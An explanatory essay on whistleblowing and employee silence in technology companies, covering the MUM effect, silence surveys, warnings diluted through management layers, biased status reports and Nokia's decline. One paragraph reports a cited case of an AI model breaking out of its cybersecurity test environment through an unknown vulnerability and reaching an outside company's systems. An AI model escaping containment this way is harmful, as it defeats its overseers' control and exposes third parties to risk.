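# How technology companies treat staff who warn of emerging risks, and what protects those staff

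## From noticing a risk to acting on it

According to Plutarch, King Tigranes of Armenia had the first man who warned him of an approaching Roman army beheaded. After that, nobody dared to bring him further news, and he sat listening to flatterers while the war spread around him. Managers in modern companies have milder tools, such as performance ratings, bonuses and the choice of who leads the next project, but employees watch how managers use them.

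A messenger is an employee who tells someone in authority about a problem, whether or not that employee caused it. The people who build or test a product often find its faults before any executive or regulator does. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, opens by stating that people who work for an organisation are often the first to know about threats to the public interest that arise there, but that fear often keeps them from reporting.

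### What the maxim asks of a company

The maxim is fairly narrow, requiring only that a company not make an employee worse off for reporting a problem. Retaliation is harm that comes to an employee because of a report, from exclusion and poor ratings to dismissal. The European Union's directive lists some forms that leave little trace on paper, such as ostracism, withheld training and a referral to a psychiatrist.

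The directive bars employers from punishing employees because they reported a problem, but it leaves employers free to make decisions that the report did not prompt. An employee who once reported a problem may still miss a promotion for unrelated reasons, and from the outside this can look identical to retaliation.

A leader can follow the maxim without agreeing with the warning. They can listen, think the warning mistaken, explain why, and leave the employee's standing as it was. EU law similarly protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report when they made it, even if they were honestly mistaken, and regardless of their motives. If protection depended on being right, employees could speak safely only once they had proof, which sometimes doesn't exist until an accident happens.

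A company can leave staff who report a risk unpunished and still not act on their warning. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from a research programme on how software teams work, reproduces a table by the sociologist Ron Westrum that sorts organisations partly by how they treat messengers. "Pathological" organisations punish them, "bureaucratic" ones neglect them, and "generative" ones train them, which DORA explains as wanting people to bring bad news so that the team can fix things. A neglected messenger keeps her job, but the fault isn't fixed. Some companies do the reverse, fixing the fault but pushing out the person who found it.

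The maxim "don't shoot the messenger" does not excuse a messenger's unrelated misconduct. If an engineer who reports a safety fault has also faked expense claims, the company can discipline her for the claims as it would anyone else. Under the European Union directive, people who report breaches remain liable for acts that are unrelated to the report or were not needed to reveal the breach, and member states must penalise those who knowingly report false information. EU aviation and maritime rules protect workers who report their own honest mistakes, but that is a separate policy with its own reasons, and a company can avoid punishing people for reporting problems without adopting it.

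### The stages of a warning

A warning has to get from the person who noticed a problem to someone who can act on it, and it can stop at several points. The person who noticed has to decide to speak up and tell a manager, the manager has to pass the warning on, and a leader has to respond. Colleagues then see what happened to the person who spoke up.

In this invented example, an engineer named Ruth works for a company that makes an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own. The next version is due out in nine days. Before each release, the company tests the agent with hacking exercises on a closed network. The test plan requires a person to watch the agent's network traffic and stop the exercise if the agent reaches anything outside that network.

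Ruth finds by chance that the traffic alerts go to the mailbox of a colleague who changed teams in the spring. Nobody has opened it for six weeks. In the logs she sees eleven outgoing connection attempts that she can't explain. They may be harmless, but an accident could have happened during those weeks without anyone seeing it. This is an emerging risk, a possible harm that people do not yet understand well and that often breaks no existing law.

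Ruth could redirect the alerts to her own mailbox in five minutes and say nothing, but that would leave six weeks of unwatched tests unexamined. She has no power to stop the tests or move the release. In *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 article that set out a step-by-step model of whistle-blowing, Near and Miceli treat this lack of authority as part of what defines a whistle-blower, who must persuade someone else to make the change. In their model, people are likely to report only if they think the matter is serious, know where to take it, believe that reporting will work and see no other way to get the same result. Their personal situation also matters, including whether they could find other work. Ruth also has to consider that an engineer on her floor held up a launch over a bug last year and hasn't led a project since, though she doesn't know whether the two are connected. Many people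 in her place delay the news, soften it or keep it to themselves, a tendency that psychologists call the MUM effect.

Ruth warns her manager in a four-sentence message. She writes that nobody has watched the agent's traffic for six weeks and that she can't account for eleven connection attempts. She doesn't know whether anything got out, and she thinks the tests should stop until someone has gone through the logs.

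Her manager is responsible for the release date and has four other problems to fit into the same weekly update. He writes to the vice-president, "monitoring on the release tests needs some clean-up, looking into it". Nothing in that line is false, but it leaves out the unexplained connections and the request to stop, so the vice-president has no reason to act.

Suppose instead that he forwards Ruth's message in full. The vice-president can stop the tests, have someone read the logs while the tests continue, or conclude that the risk is small and carry on. The vice-president can treat Ruth well while doing any of these. The vice-president can also attribute the message to a grudge or dismiss it as a technicality. Researchers call it the deaf effect when decision-makers disregard a warning that has reached them.

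Near and Miceli distinguish two decisions the organisation makes, whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. Any combination is possible. The vice-president might halt the tests, be privately relieved, and still leave Ruth off the next project because she is "difficult in a crunch".

Ruth's colleagues never read the messages, but they know that she raised something and that the release slipped by four days. They also know whether, a month later, she took charge of test monitoring or got the worst rating of her career. If she got the bad rating, some of them will keep quiet when they next find something odd in a log. This is the chilling effect, and her company can't easily measure it because warnings that nobody gives leave no record.

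### Inside the company and outside it

Everything Ruth has done so far is an internal report, a warning made inside the company to a manager, a hotline, a safety team or the board. An external report goes to someone outside, such as a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public. The European Union's directive uses the term more narrowly, with "external reporting" meaning telling the responsible authorities and "public disclosure" meaning making the information public. The broader sense is more useful for following a warning, because once the warning goes outside, the company no longer controls who hears it.

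There is a practical case for reporting internally first, because Ruth's colleagues can open the logs this afternoon, whereas a regulator would first have to learn that the logs exist. The EU's legislators also wanted information to quickly reach the people closest to the problem who have the power to fix it. The directive therefore encourages people to report internally first where the employer can deal with the breach and the person sees no risk of retaliation. But an internal report often goes to people who have something to lose from it, as Ruth's does. When the executives who set the release date are part of the problem, the company's board is a useful recipient because it sits above them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a set of proposals for governing the most advanced AI systems, mentions both a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients.

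Near and Miceli describe employees who complain inside the organisation, see no suitable action, and start the process again in public. Others go through it again with a new complaint, about the retaliation they suffered for the first. If the vice-president ignores Ruth and she considers writing to a regulator, she must decide again whether to speak, but she now knows more about how her company reacts and has more to lose.

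Most of what engineers tell their managers is ordinary disagreement. If Ruth thought that the company should buy a better monitoring tool, or test the agent for another month, she would be objecting to a choice that her managers are entitled to make. That would be dissent, but not whistle-blowing, which Near and Miceli define as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people who may be able to act on them. Quarrels between two employees are a separate matter, which the EU directive allows member states to send to other procedures.

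The definition needs to be slightly broader for new technology, because a practice can be dangerous before anyone has judged it illegitimate. A whistleblower is therefore a current or former insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the company. Ruth fits this definition because the company's plan promises that someone is watching, nobody is, and strangers could be harmed. She would probably be surprised to be called a whistleblower, since in her view she just told her manager about a broken alert.

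Whistleblowing is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary work when a person's job is to find faults. Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, that safety researchers and red-teamers (who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) raise risks as a routine part of their work. An employer can then argue that such a person was merely doing her job and that legal whistleblower protections do not cover her.

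### Why emerging risks are hard to report

Ruth has less to go on than an accountant who finds a forged invoice, which is itself evidence of something illegal. She has an unread mailbox and eleven lines in a log. To learn whether the agent reached anything outside the network, she would need records from systems she can't open, and someone would have to order a search of them. She therefore has to report her concern before she has the evidence that would justify it. The European Union allowed for this problem in the directive's preamble, which extends protection to people who have reasonable concerns or suspicions without positive evidence, but excludes unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay. Readers could disagree about whether Ruth's eleven lines support a reasonable suspicion or only a rumour.

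Staff may also have no law to point to. Whistleblower statutes often protect reports of legal violations, and, as Ganz and Koch observe, nobody can report a violation of a law that does not exist. The EU directive also covers conduct that is formally lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule, though a rule must still exist. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give an example close to Ruth's. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They imagine an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether current American law would have protected that employee.

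Few people could check what Ruth says. Ganz and Koch note that people outside AI companies rarely understand either the technology or the culture in which it develops. Inside the company, perhaps only Ruth and the two people who designed the test can judge whether those connection attempts look alarming, so her manager has to take somebody's word for it. With so few people involved, an anonymous hotline would also give her little anonymity, because anyone who knew the system could quickly guess who had written the message.

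The release date makes all of this worse, because everyone at the company can work out what a week's delay would cost, but not how much risk eleven unexplained connections pose. If Ruth waits for better evidence, the nine days will pass and the product will ship while she gathers it. If she speaks up now, she will be asking for an expensive pause because of something she admits she doesn't understand. If the logs then turn out to be clean, the release will have slipped for nothing, and everyone will know that her message delayed it.

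## Why employees keep bad news to themselves

Ruth has a career to protect, but people are slow to pass on bad news even when they have almost nothing to lose. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in the 1970 experiment that introduced the term "MUM effect". According to *The MUM Effect*, a summary of the research by the consultancy The Decision Lab, participants thought they had come to compare deodorants. As they worked, they overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home immediately. Some heard that the news for him was very good, and others heard that it was very bad. Then a man playing Lester walked in.

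*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester there was a message for him. When the news was good, 82 percent also told him so, but when it was bad only 26 percent did, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. The sample is small, but the gap is large. Both groups felt equally responsible for passing the message on and were confident that they had understood it, so confusion doesn't explain the difference.

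Most people in the bad-news group told Lester only the easy part, that he should call home. Ruth's manager did much the same when he wrote that monitoring needed "some clean-up".

In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and Conlee changed who heard the news. As Head and colleagues describe the experiment, each participant sat in a waiting room with two people who secretly worked for the experimenters, one of whom was expecting a call. Both left the room, the message arrived, and one of them came back. When the bystander came back, 85 percent of participants told him about the call and whether the news was good or bad. When the person expecting the call came back, every participant passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news.

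People share bad news fairly freely with anyone it doesn't hurt. Ruth would probably find it easy to tell a friend on another team about the unread mailbox over lunch. It is much harder to tell her manager, whose release date the problem threatens. A whole floor of engineers can therefore know about a problem before anyone with the power to fix it does.

The effect also appears in ordinary work. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, cites a study of an agency for disabled people, where staff took longer to tell applicants that they had been refused aid than that they had been granted it. Dibble also tested whether such gaps arise only because people are quick to share good news. He had 114 participants report a high, middling or low test score to a stranger. The lower the score, the longer they waited, which suggests that they were both eager to share good news and reluctant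 to share bad news.

### Discomfort or appearances

People may withhold bad news because they don't want to upset the person hearing it, or because they worry about looking callous. Letting employees report anonymously should therefore help more when they are worried about how they look than when they are uncomfortable hurting someone.

In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tried to find out whether people hesitate to give bad news because they dread causing distress or because they do not want to seem heartless. Participants gave a test-taker, who was in on the experiment, his result on a supposed intelligence test. Some believed that he could see them through a two-way mirror, and others believed that he could not. If they dreaded causing distress, they should have been slow to report a failure in both cases, but they were slow only when they thought he could see them. Bond and Anderson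 concluded that the hesitation was a public display.

Dibble did not find this conclusive. The participants were strangers to the test-taker, so they had little reason to care about his feelings. People who can't see each other also sense less of each other's emotion, so hiding the participants may have reduced their discomfort as well as removing their audience.

Dibble ran an experiment with 165 pairs of women, some of them friends and some strangers. One woman in each pair took a test of reading other people's body language, and the other marked it. Dibble had secretly swapped the answer sheet for one that scored either 30 or 85 percent, and he timed how long the marker took to speak to her partner. Markers took longer when the score was low, and it made no difference whether the partner was a friend.

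The published article on this experiment, *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), concludes that concern for appearances fits the data better. This inference seems fairly weak, because friends may worry less than strangers do about how they look to each other but more about each other's feelings, and the two differences could cancel out. Dibble had allowed that both motives might operate at once.

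His recordings also show how people soften bad news. Markers questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. An engineer who says "this is probably nothing" before describing a fault does something similar and gives her manager a reason to do nothing. Sometimes she means it. Ruth's doubt is honest, so it is hard for her to express it without also playing down the risk.

In a field experiment reported in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the cards that carried good news, though only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders had no audience to impress, so concern for appearances does not seem to explain all of the reluctance to pass on bad news.

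A clear duty to deliver bad news may change how people behave. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who had to tell supervisors whether the company had approved their budget requests. The students chose to deliver refusals face to face more often than by memo or telephone, although the researchers had expected them to use memos to avoid doing so in person. Head and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier studies partly to the role and partly to the explicit instruction to pass the decisions on. But these managers were giving bad news to people below them, who had no power over their careers, while an employee with bad news for her boss is telling someone who does have that power.

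### When speaking up is worth the risk

The worst that Rosen and Tesser's participants faced was an awkward minute with a stranger. An employee might lose her job. A simple rule describes her choice. She speaks up if

p × b > q × c

where p is the chance that her report changes something, b is the value of that change to her, q is the chance that someone punishes her for reporting, and c is what the punishment would cost her. The units are arbitrary, because only the comparison matters.

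Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her manager will act on her warning (p = 0.2), and she values the fix at 50. She thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that she will be punished (q = 0.05), and she rates the harm of punishment at 100. The expected benefit is 10 and the expected harm is 5, so she speaks up.

Then the company dismisses a colleague who had raised a similar problem. Her own evidence is the same as before, but she now puts the chance of punishment at 0.15. The comparison becomes 10 against 15, so she stays silent. She may not know why the company dismissed her colleague, and the dismissal may even have been fair, but it still has this chilling effect as long as she thinks the warning might have been the reason.

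She could also fall silent without any new threat. Suppose nobody has lost a job, but her last few warnings got no reply, and she now thinks the chance of changing anything is only 0.05. Her expected gain from speaking up is 2.5, against an expected loss of 5, so she says nothing. To her manager, this looks the same as fear, but a promise not to punish her would do little because she is silent for a different reason: she thinks nobody listens.

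The value b is what the fix is worth to her, which may be far less than it is worth to everyone else. If the fault could do 10,000 units of harm to the company and its customers, on the same scale, a 5 percent chance of fixing it is worth 500 to them. She is still comparing 2.5 with 5, so staying silent can be sensible for her even when it does them great harm.

The rule also suggests that a dismissal tends to silence people with uncertain evidence before those with proof, so early warnings of emerging risks are among the first to be lost. With the chance of punishment at 0.15 and the other values unchanged, an employee speaks up only if she thinks the chance of success is above 0.3. An engineer with proof of a fault might put it at 0.5 and still report it, since the expected gain of 25 is more than the expected loss of 15. Someone who has only eleven odd lines in a log probably can't put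 the chance that high.

The rule leaves something out, though. It treats a report as free unless someone punishes it, whereas the MUM experiments suggest that giving bad news is unpleasant in itself. It also takes time to write a warning and answer questions about it. If these certain costs are e, she speaks up only if

p × b > q × c + e

If e is 3 and the chance of success is 0.05, she stays silent even when she is sure that nobody will punish her, because 2.5 is less than 3. Ending retaliation may therefore not be enough to get her to speak up.

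Few employees do this arithmetic, but Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, liken the decision to a calculation of expected harms and benefits. They add that such a calculation leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily recall things that match their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. The q in the rule is the employee's own estimate of the chance of punishment, which can be much higher than the real rate.

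### What employees fear

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees about times when they had kept a concern from their bosses. The interviewees worked in industries such as consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and advertising, and all were taking part-time business classes at one university. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up at work.

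The figure of 34 out of 40 includes anyone who had kept quiet even once in their current job. The interviewees had also volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, so people with a story to tell may have been more likely to take part. The study is more useful for learning what people kept quiet about and why than for estimating how common silence is.

Much of what the interviewees kept to themselves was routine. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned, and 35 percent had kept quiet about problems in how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it. Ethical or fairness issues came up in 20 percent of the interviews. One man at a non-profit organisation said he and his colleagues generally didn't tell the project directors about holes in the research process.

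Most interviewees gave more than one reason for their silence, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent. The last column shows where each reason fits in the rule.

| What the employee expected | Share of interviewees | Part of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A reputation as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% | q and c |
| Damage to working relationships | 27.5% | q and c |
| No change, whatever she said | 25% | p |
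| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | q and c |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% | e |

Dismissal and lost promotions are the punishments that company policies can most easily forbid, but fear of them ranks fourth among employees' reasons for staying silent. People worried more about what colleagues would think of them. One consultant said she wasn't concerned about promotion and instead asked, "will I become an outcast in the family?" A manager's sincere promise that nobody will lose a job for raising a problem may not ease this fear.

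A reputation can also damage an employee's career without anyone deciding to punish her. Milliken and colleagues describe how this might happen, in what they call speculative theory building. Coworkers start to see her as a troublemaker and trust her less. They leave her out of discussions and stop helping with her projects, so her work suffers. She then gets a poor rating that accurately reflects her work, even though the work got worse because she spoke up. She would find it very hard to show that this was retaliation, and her manager might honestly believe that it wasn't.

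The label also makes her next warning riskier for her and less likely to change anything. If people already think she likes stirring things up, they may hear a sincere question as an attempt to cause trouble.

A quarter of the interviewees doubted that speaking up would make any difference. A man in the entertainment industry said of his superiors, "If they are not hearing – how hard do you push?" Managers can easily miss this kind of silence, because they have threatened nobody and may think they are approachable.

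About a third of the interviewees blamed their silence on inexperience, short tenure or low rank. Milliken and colleagues suggest that such employees see bad consequences as more likely because they have little power, and may also doubt that anyone would take them seriously. It could therefore be reasonable for a senior engineer to report a fault and for a new one to keep quiet about it.

### How silence spreads

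Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. This fits the waiting-room experiment, in which people shared bad news more readily with bystanders than with the person it affected. A manager who hears nothing therefore can't conclude that nobody has noticed a problem.

Some interviewees had learned from their own experience to keep quiet. A man at a non-profit organisation suggested new ideas at a meeting, and senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy. He then received unkind emails, and after that he was careful about speaking. Others had learned from how someone else was treated. A woman at a financial services firm knew that another person had already taken the same issue to the boss, who replied that the person had got what they deserved and shouldn't expect more. She concluded that she would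 get nowhere and only make herself look bad.

A single bad story can discourage employees from raising concerns, even in a company that usually treats messengers well. Employees hear about the engineer who held up a launch and hasn't led a project since, but rarely about a warning that a manager received politely and dealt with quickly. If the engineer's story is the only one an employee knows, it will shape her estimate of the risk of speaking up more than the company's actual record, which she can't see.

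Some employees stay silent without even roughly weighing whether to speak up. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. In interviews at a large corporation, they first found that people were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to test whether the same beliefs existed more widely, and developed measures of five of them in two further studies. These measures helped explain silence at work that other known factors did not account for.

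*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a short blog summary, lists five beliefs that discourage employees from speaking up. One is that the boss identifies with whatever the employee wants to criticise, and so will take the criticism personally. The others are that employees need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, that they shouldn't embarrass the boss, and that speaking up has bad consequences for them.

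Several of these beliefs are good manners in ordinary circumstances but work badly for emerging risks. Ruth has no solid data to offer, and if she never goes over her manager's head, she has no one else to tell when he suppresses the warning. Because people take such beliefs for granted, they may also carry them over from earlier jobs. New staff could then never test whether a company treats its messengers well, even if it does. Psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring embarrassment or punishment, would have to overcome habits that the team did not create.

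### Bad news about software projects

Software projects are a good place to study this silence because many run into trouble that the people doing the work can see early. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* notes that researchers have linked employees' reluctance to report bad news to the failure of such projects and to escalation, where a company keeps putting money into a project that is going wrong.

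Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, combined research on the MUM effect with research on whistle-blowing. Their experiment varied how much harm would follow if a person failed to report a project's problems, and how much wrongdoing that person had observed. They measured how reluctant people were to report the problems inside and outside the organisation. Their model explained a significant part of the variation in reluctance, and the results suggested that internal and external reporting differ in some respects.

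Fifteen years later, Petter, Randolph and colleagues repeated the experiment almost exactly in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (2016). They confirmed the central finding that people who think someone ought to report bad news also feel more personally responsible for reporting it, though only inside the organisation. Someone like Ruth may feel strongly that she should tell her vice-president about the log but feel no duty to tell a regulator.

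In the original study, people who felt more responsible for reporting were less reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, but in the replication they were more reluctant. The studies therefore disagree about the step that matters most to a company, which is going from feeling responsible to telling the boss.

Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals, and the laws that followed them, may have made people more sensitive to these situations. That may be right, though the experiment can't show it. People who feel responsible for reporting a problem may also expect to be blamed for it, which would give them more reason to stay quiet. With only these two results, a company would be unwise to rely on employees' sense of duty to ensure that they report bad news to management.

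The replication also casts doubt on the idea that people will speak up if a problem is bad enough. Participants who saw a project as riskier were not necessarily more likely to think that someone should report its status, and perceived wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible they felt for reporting. An employee can be convinced that a risk is serious, which is Near and Miceli's first condition, and still conclude that reporting it is not up to her.

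### How far role-play predicts conduct

Participants in experiments like these don't risk a real job or promotion when they say they would tell their boss about a failing project. Researchers can still learn how people think a warning should be passed on, but participants may overstate how willing they would be to speak up at work.

Dibble's later work shows that the method can also change the apparent reason for silence. In Dibble (2017), *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, students imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result, and that the friend then asked whether they knew it. The friend had passed in some versions, and in others had failed and would not graduate on time. Among the 309 students whose answers Dibble analysed, average reluctance to share the result, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.44 when it was bad and 2.27 when it was good.

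The MUM effect appeared clearly in an imagined situation, as it had in live ones, but the motives seemed different. Reluctance was mainly associated with fear of distressing the friend. Fear of being blamed had a small effect, and fear of making a bad impression had no significant effect. It also made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email, although a worry about appearances should be strongest face to face.

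This contradicts what Bond and Anderson found when they timed people's behaviour, and it doesn't fit the published reading of Dibble's own experiment with the 165 pairs. Dibble suggests that close friends may have less need to impress each other. That can't be the whole explanation, because real friends in the earlier experiment hesitated as long as strangers did. The methods also differed, since he had timed the women's behaviour, while the students reported their feelings about a hypothetical situation. People may sincerely believe they are sparing a friend when they are partly protecting themselves.

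Role-play therefore seems reasonably good at showing whether people will hesitate, but not why. That is a problem for a company that surveys its staff about speaking up. If employees say they keep quiet out of consideration for their managers, the company might teach them to criticize tactfully, when they need some reason to think they won't suffer for criticizing.

The workplace interviews also show a gap between people's sense of duty and their behaviour. One man at a financial services firm told Milliken and colleagues about a co-worker whom the firm was pushing out for no clear reason. He had a strong relationship with the co-worker's bosses and felt a moral duty to speak to them. He might well have said he would speak up if a questionnaire had asked him about an imaginary colleague. But he was afraid that the bosses would fire him or that he would fall out of favour, and he said, "In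 the end, I did nothing."

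## How warnings weaken on the way up

Ruth's message had to get past only one manager to reach a vice-president. In a larger company, a warning may have to get past four. Each manager who passes it on is bringing bad news to his own boss, often about work he is responsible for, so he has much the same reasons to keep quiet as the employee who first raised it.

In another invented example, Tomas tests batteries that people install in their homes. In the last round of tests, three of 200 batteries overheated when they lost their internet connection while charging, and he doesn't know why. The table shows how his warning might weaken on its way to the chief executive.

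| Writer | Message to the next person up |
|---|---|
| Tomas | "This could fail badly. Three of 200 batteries overheated when they went offline while charging. We don't know why, and we shouldn't ship until we do." |
| Team lead | "Three of 200 batteries overheated when they went offline. We don't know why yet and may need more time." |
| Engineering manager | "A few batteries ran hot in offline tests. The team is looking for the cause." |
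| Director | "Testing is nearly done. One heat issue in rare conditions is still open." |
| Vice-president | "On track to ship. Some risks remain." |

Nobody in this chain meant to deceive anyone. The team lead thought "fail badly" sounded alarmist when only three batteries had overheated. The engineering manager left out the numbers because he expected to find the cause within days. The director had to fit nine projects on one page, and he called the conditions rare although nobody had checked how often home connections drop. Each of them could think his version a fair summary of the one he had received, but only the team lead saw what Tomas wrote.

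The chief executive can't act on a warning that "some risks remain", because that is true of every product the company makes. The warning may also come too late, since it can take four weeks to arrive if each manager saves it for a weekly report.

### The relay calculation

Suppose each of the four managers passes a warning on intact with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the chief executive intact is

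0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Each manager is fairly reliable, yet the company loses or weakens more than half of its warnings. If each manager had a 0.95 probability of passing a warning on intact, about 81 percent of warnings would arrive intact.

Suppose Tomas can also write directly to someone on the chief executive's staff, and that this route works half the time. The warning fails to arrive only if both routes fail, which happens with probability 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.30, so it arrives about 70 percent of the time. Without the direct route, each manager would have to pass on about 92 percent of warnings intact to match that rate.

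In the calculation, a warning is either intact or lost, but a softened warning might still prompt a careful reader to ask questions. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of recovering lost information, although a director who phones Tomas can learn everything that two managers left out.

It also assumes that each manager is equally likely to pass a warning on however many layers there are, which may be wrong. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) sets out two opposing predictions. Information economists expect middle managers to pass more suggestions upward as the hierarchy grows, so that the company doesn't miss good ones. Organisational psychologists expect them to pass on fewer, because hierarchy makes them worry about how others will judge them and feel that they have little control.

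The most doubtful assumption is that each manager's decision to pass on a warning is independent of the others' decisions. Suppose all four managers fear the same executive, who champions one product, and half of the company's warnings concern that product. The managers pass on every warning about other products, but each passes on only 60 percent of those they receive about this one. Each manager's average is still 0.8. About 56 percent of all warnings now arrive, up from 41 percent, but only 13 percent of the warnings about the executive's product get through.

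Fear of the executive can also make the direct route useless. If staff use it for every problem except those with his product, it still carries half of all warnings, but those warnings would have arrived anyway. If he had no influence over the route, and it worked half the time for warnings about his product as well, the 13 percent would rise to more than half.

### Slanted status reports

Researchers can study this loss in the regular status reports that software projects produce. In *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007), Snow, Keil and Wallace reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers to study how they slant these reports. They found that the managers wrote biased reports 60 percent of the time, and that the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Keil, Smith, Iacovou and Thompson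 later described the work in a review, *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014).

On those figures, more than 40 percent of reports made a project look better than its manager believed it was, and fewer than 20 percent made it look worse. The 0.8 in the relay calculation may therefore be too high, though a slightly optimistic report doesn't necessarily mean a warning was lost. The percentages measure how often managers slanted their reports, but not by how much.

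Managers can also misjudge a project in good faith. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) distinguishes such errors from bias, the tendency to report a better status than the manager perceives. In its probability model, error and bias together can make the reported status differ greatly from the true one, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the bias. Snow and his colleagues' results suggest that pessimists write the most accurate reports because their pessimism tends to offset their errors, so an executive who always prefers optimistic managers may be getting less accurate reports.

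The 2014 review draws on 14 studies conducted over 15 years, each involving at least one of its authors. They include interviews with project staff and auditors, large written surveys, and laboratory experiments. Because the review summarizes its authors' own research, it is less independent than a review of the whole field would be, but it covers several points at which a warning can weaken.

In one study, employees were less likely to report a possible problem if they believed they were responsible for it or thought there was still time to fix it. Both conditions often hold for middle managers. Tomas's director is responsible for the battery and has weeks left before it ships, so he can tell himself that the problem will be fixed before anyone above him needs to know.

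Managers' ambitions matter too. A survey of about 250 team members on state government projects suggested that people with higher career aspirations, or a greater willingness to take risks, were more likely to misreport. If companies promote ambitious people, a warning may pass through more of them as it moves up, though the survey didn't test this.

Powerful sponsors seem to make reports less accurate. In a survey of project managers, misreporting increased with the gap in power between the manager and the executive who received the report. The executive's power over the manager's future career strongly predicted optimistic bias. In another study, project managers said they would be less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior executive had repeatedly championed. One interviewee said that telling an executive to stop such a project would be "career suicide, to be honest".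 The same sponsor can frighten every manager between himself and the engineers, so the independence assumption also fails.

Staff are more likely to report problems honestly when they trust their superiors. When researchers asked members of the Project Management Institute, a professional body, about an imaginary failing project, trust in their supervisor had the strongest effect on their willingness to expose it. In another study, project managers described how they had reported on a recent real project, and those who trusted the senior executive less misreported more.

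A company that responds by sending in auditors can make the problem worse. In a study of state government managers who reported to an IT oversight board, Keil and colleagues found several cases in which audits led to growing distrust. Project staff tried to hide the true status of their work. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and looked harder, and the staff then hid more. The study was still unpublished when the review came out. However, *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information systems professionals in government agencies, found that respondents were more likely to slant their reports on projects that lacked controls, and on large and important projects. The two studies could both be right if controls help until staff come to see them as a threat.

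HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, shows how a warning can reach some leaders and still fail to spread. According to the 2014 review, an outside consulting firm clearly warned of problems in March 2013, and some senior White House officials learned of its report in April. Yet some lawmakers said Congress heard as late as September that the project was on track. The site launched on 1 October and ran into serious trouble. President Obama later said he wouldn't have launched it if he had known it wasn't going to work.

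### Fear at Nokia

Between 2007 and 2010, Nokia's share of the world's smartphone sales fell from 49 to 34 percent, while Apple's rose from 3 to 16 percent. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) argues that fear inside Nokia contributed to this decline by keeping its leaders from learning how badly its software was doing. The study draws on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, conducted between November 2012 and February 2014 and mainly about events from 2005 to 2010.

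Top managers feared competitors and shareholders. One recalled that his hair stood on end when he learned the iPhone would run an operating system Apple had developed for its computers. The managers also believed investors would punish them if they missed their quarterly targets.

Middle managers mostly feared people inside Nokia. Interviewees said the chairman, who had also been chief executive until 2006, shouted at people in front of their colleagues. Another senior executive once struck a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Most interviewees had seen such behaviour or heard stories about it, so one outburst could frighten people who hadn't been in the room. Middle managers also feared each other. A software manager said that if you criticised someone in front of the chief executive, that person would do the same to you at the first chance.

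Nokia staff who fell out of favour had few places to go, because Finland had few other technology companies of Nokia's standing. Frequent reorganisations also meant that staff sometimes had to reapply for their own jobs. When one manager suggested criticising a top manager's decision, his colleague replied that he didn't have the courage because he had a family and small children.

Middle managers therefore left out delays and missing features. Some promised dates they privately thought impossible, because rival teams were promising early delivery to win resources. One unit kept quiet about an expected delay because it thought another unit would have to admit one first, which would let it ask for six more weeks without taking the blame. Interviewees also described demonstrations that faked progress and managers who hid unfavourable usability tests. One recalled a supervisor telling staff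 to move the points on a chart to make the results look better before he presented it to senior executives.

So top managers believed that better phones were almost ready. One said that products came out a year or two late but were always described as one or two months away. This gave managers little reason to start a six-month repair on a product that seemed to need only another month. Nokia's first touch-screen phone came out about a year and a half late. When the N97, which Nokia meant to beat the iPhone, turned out not to work properly in 2009, a top manager found the failure "sudden and unexpected".

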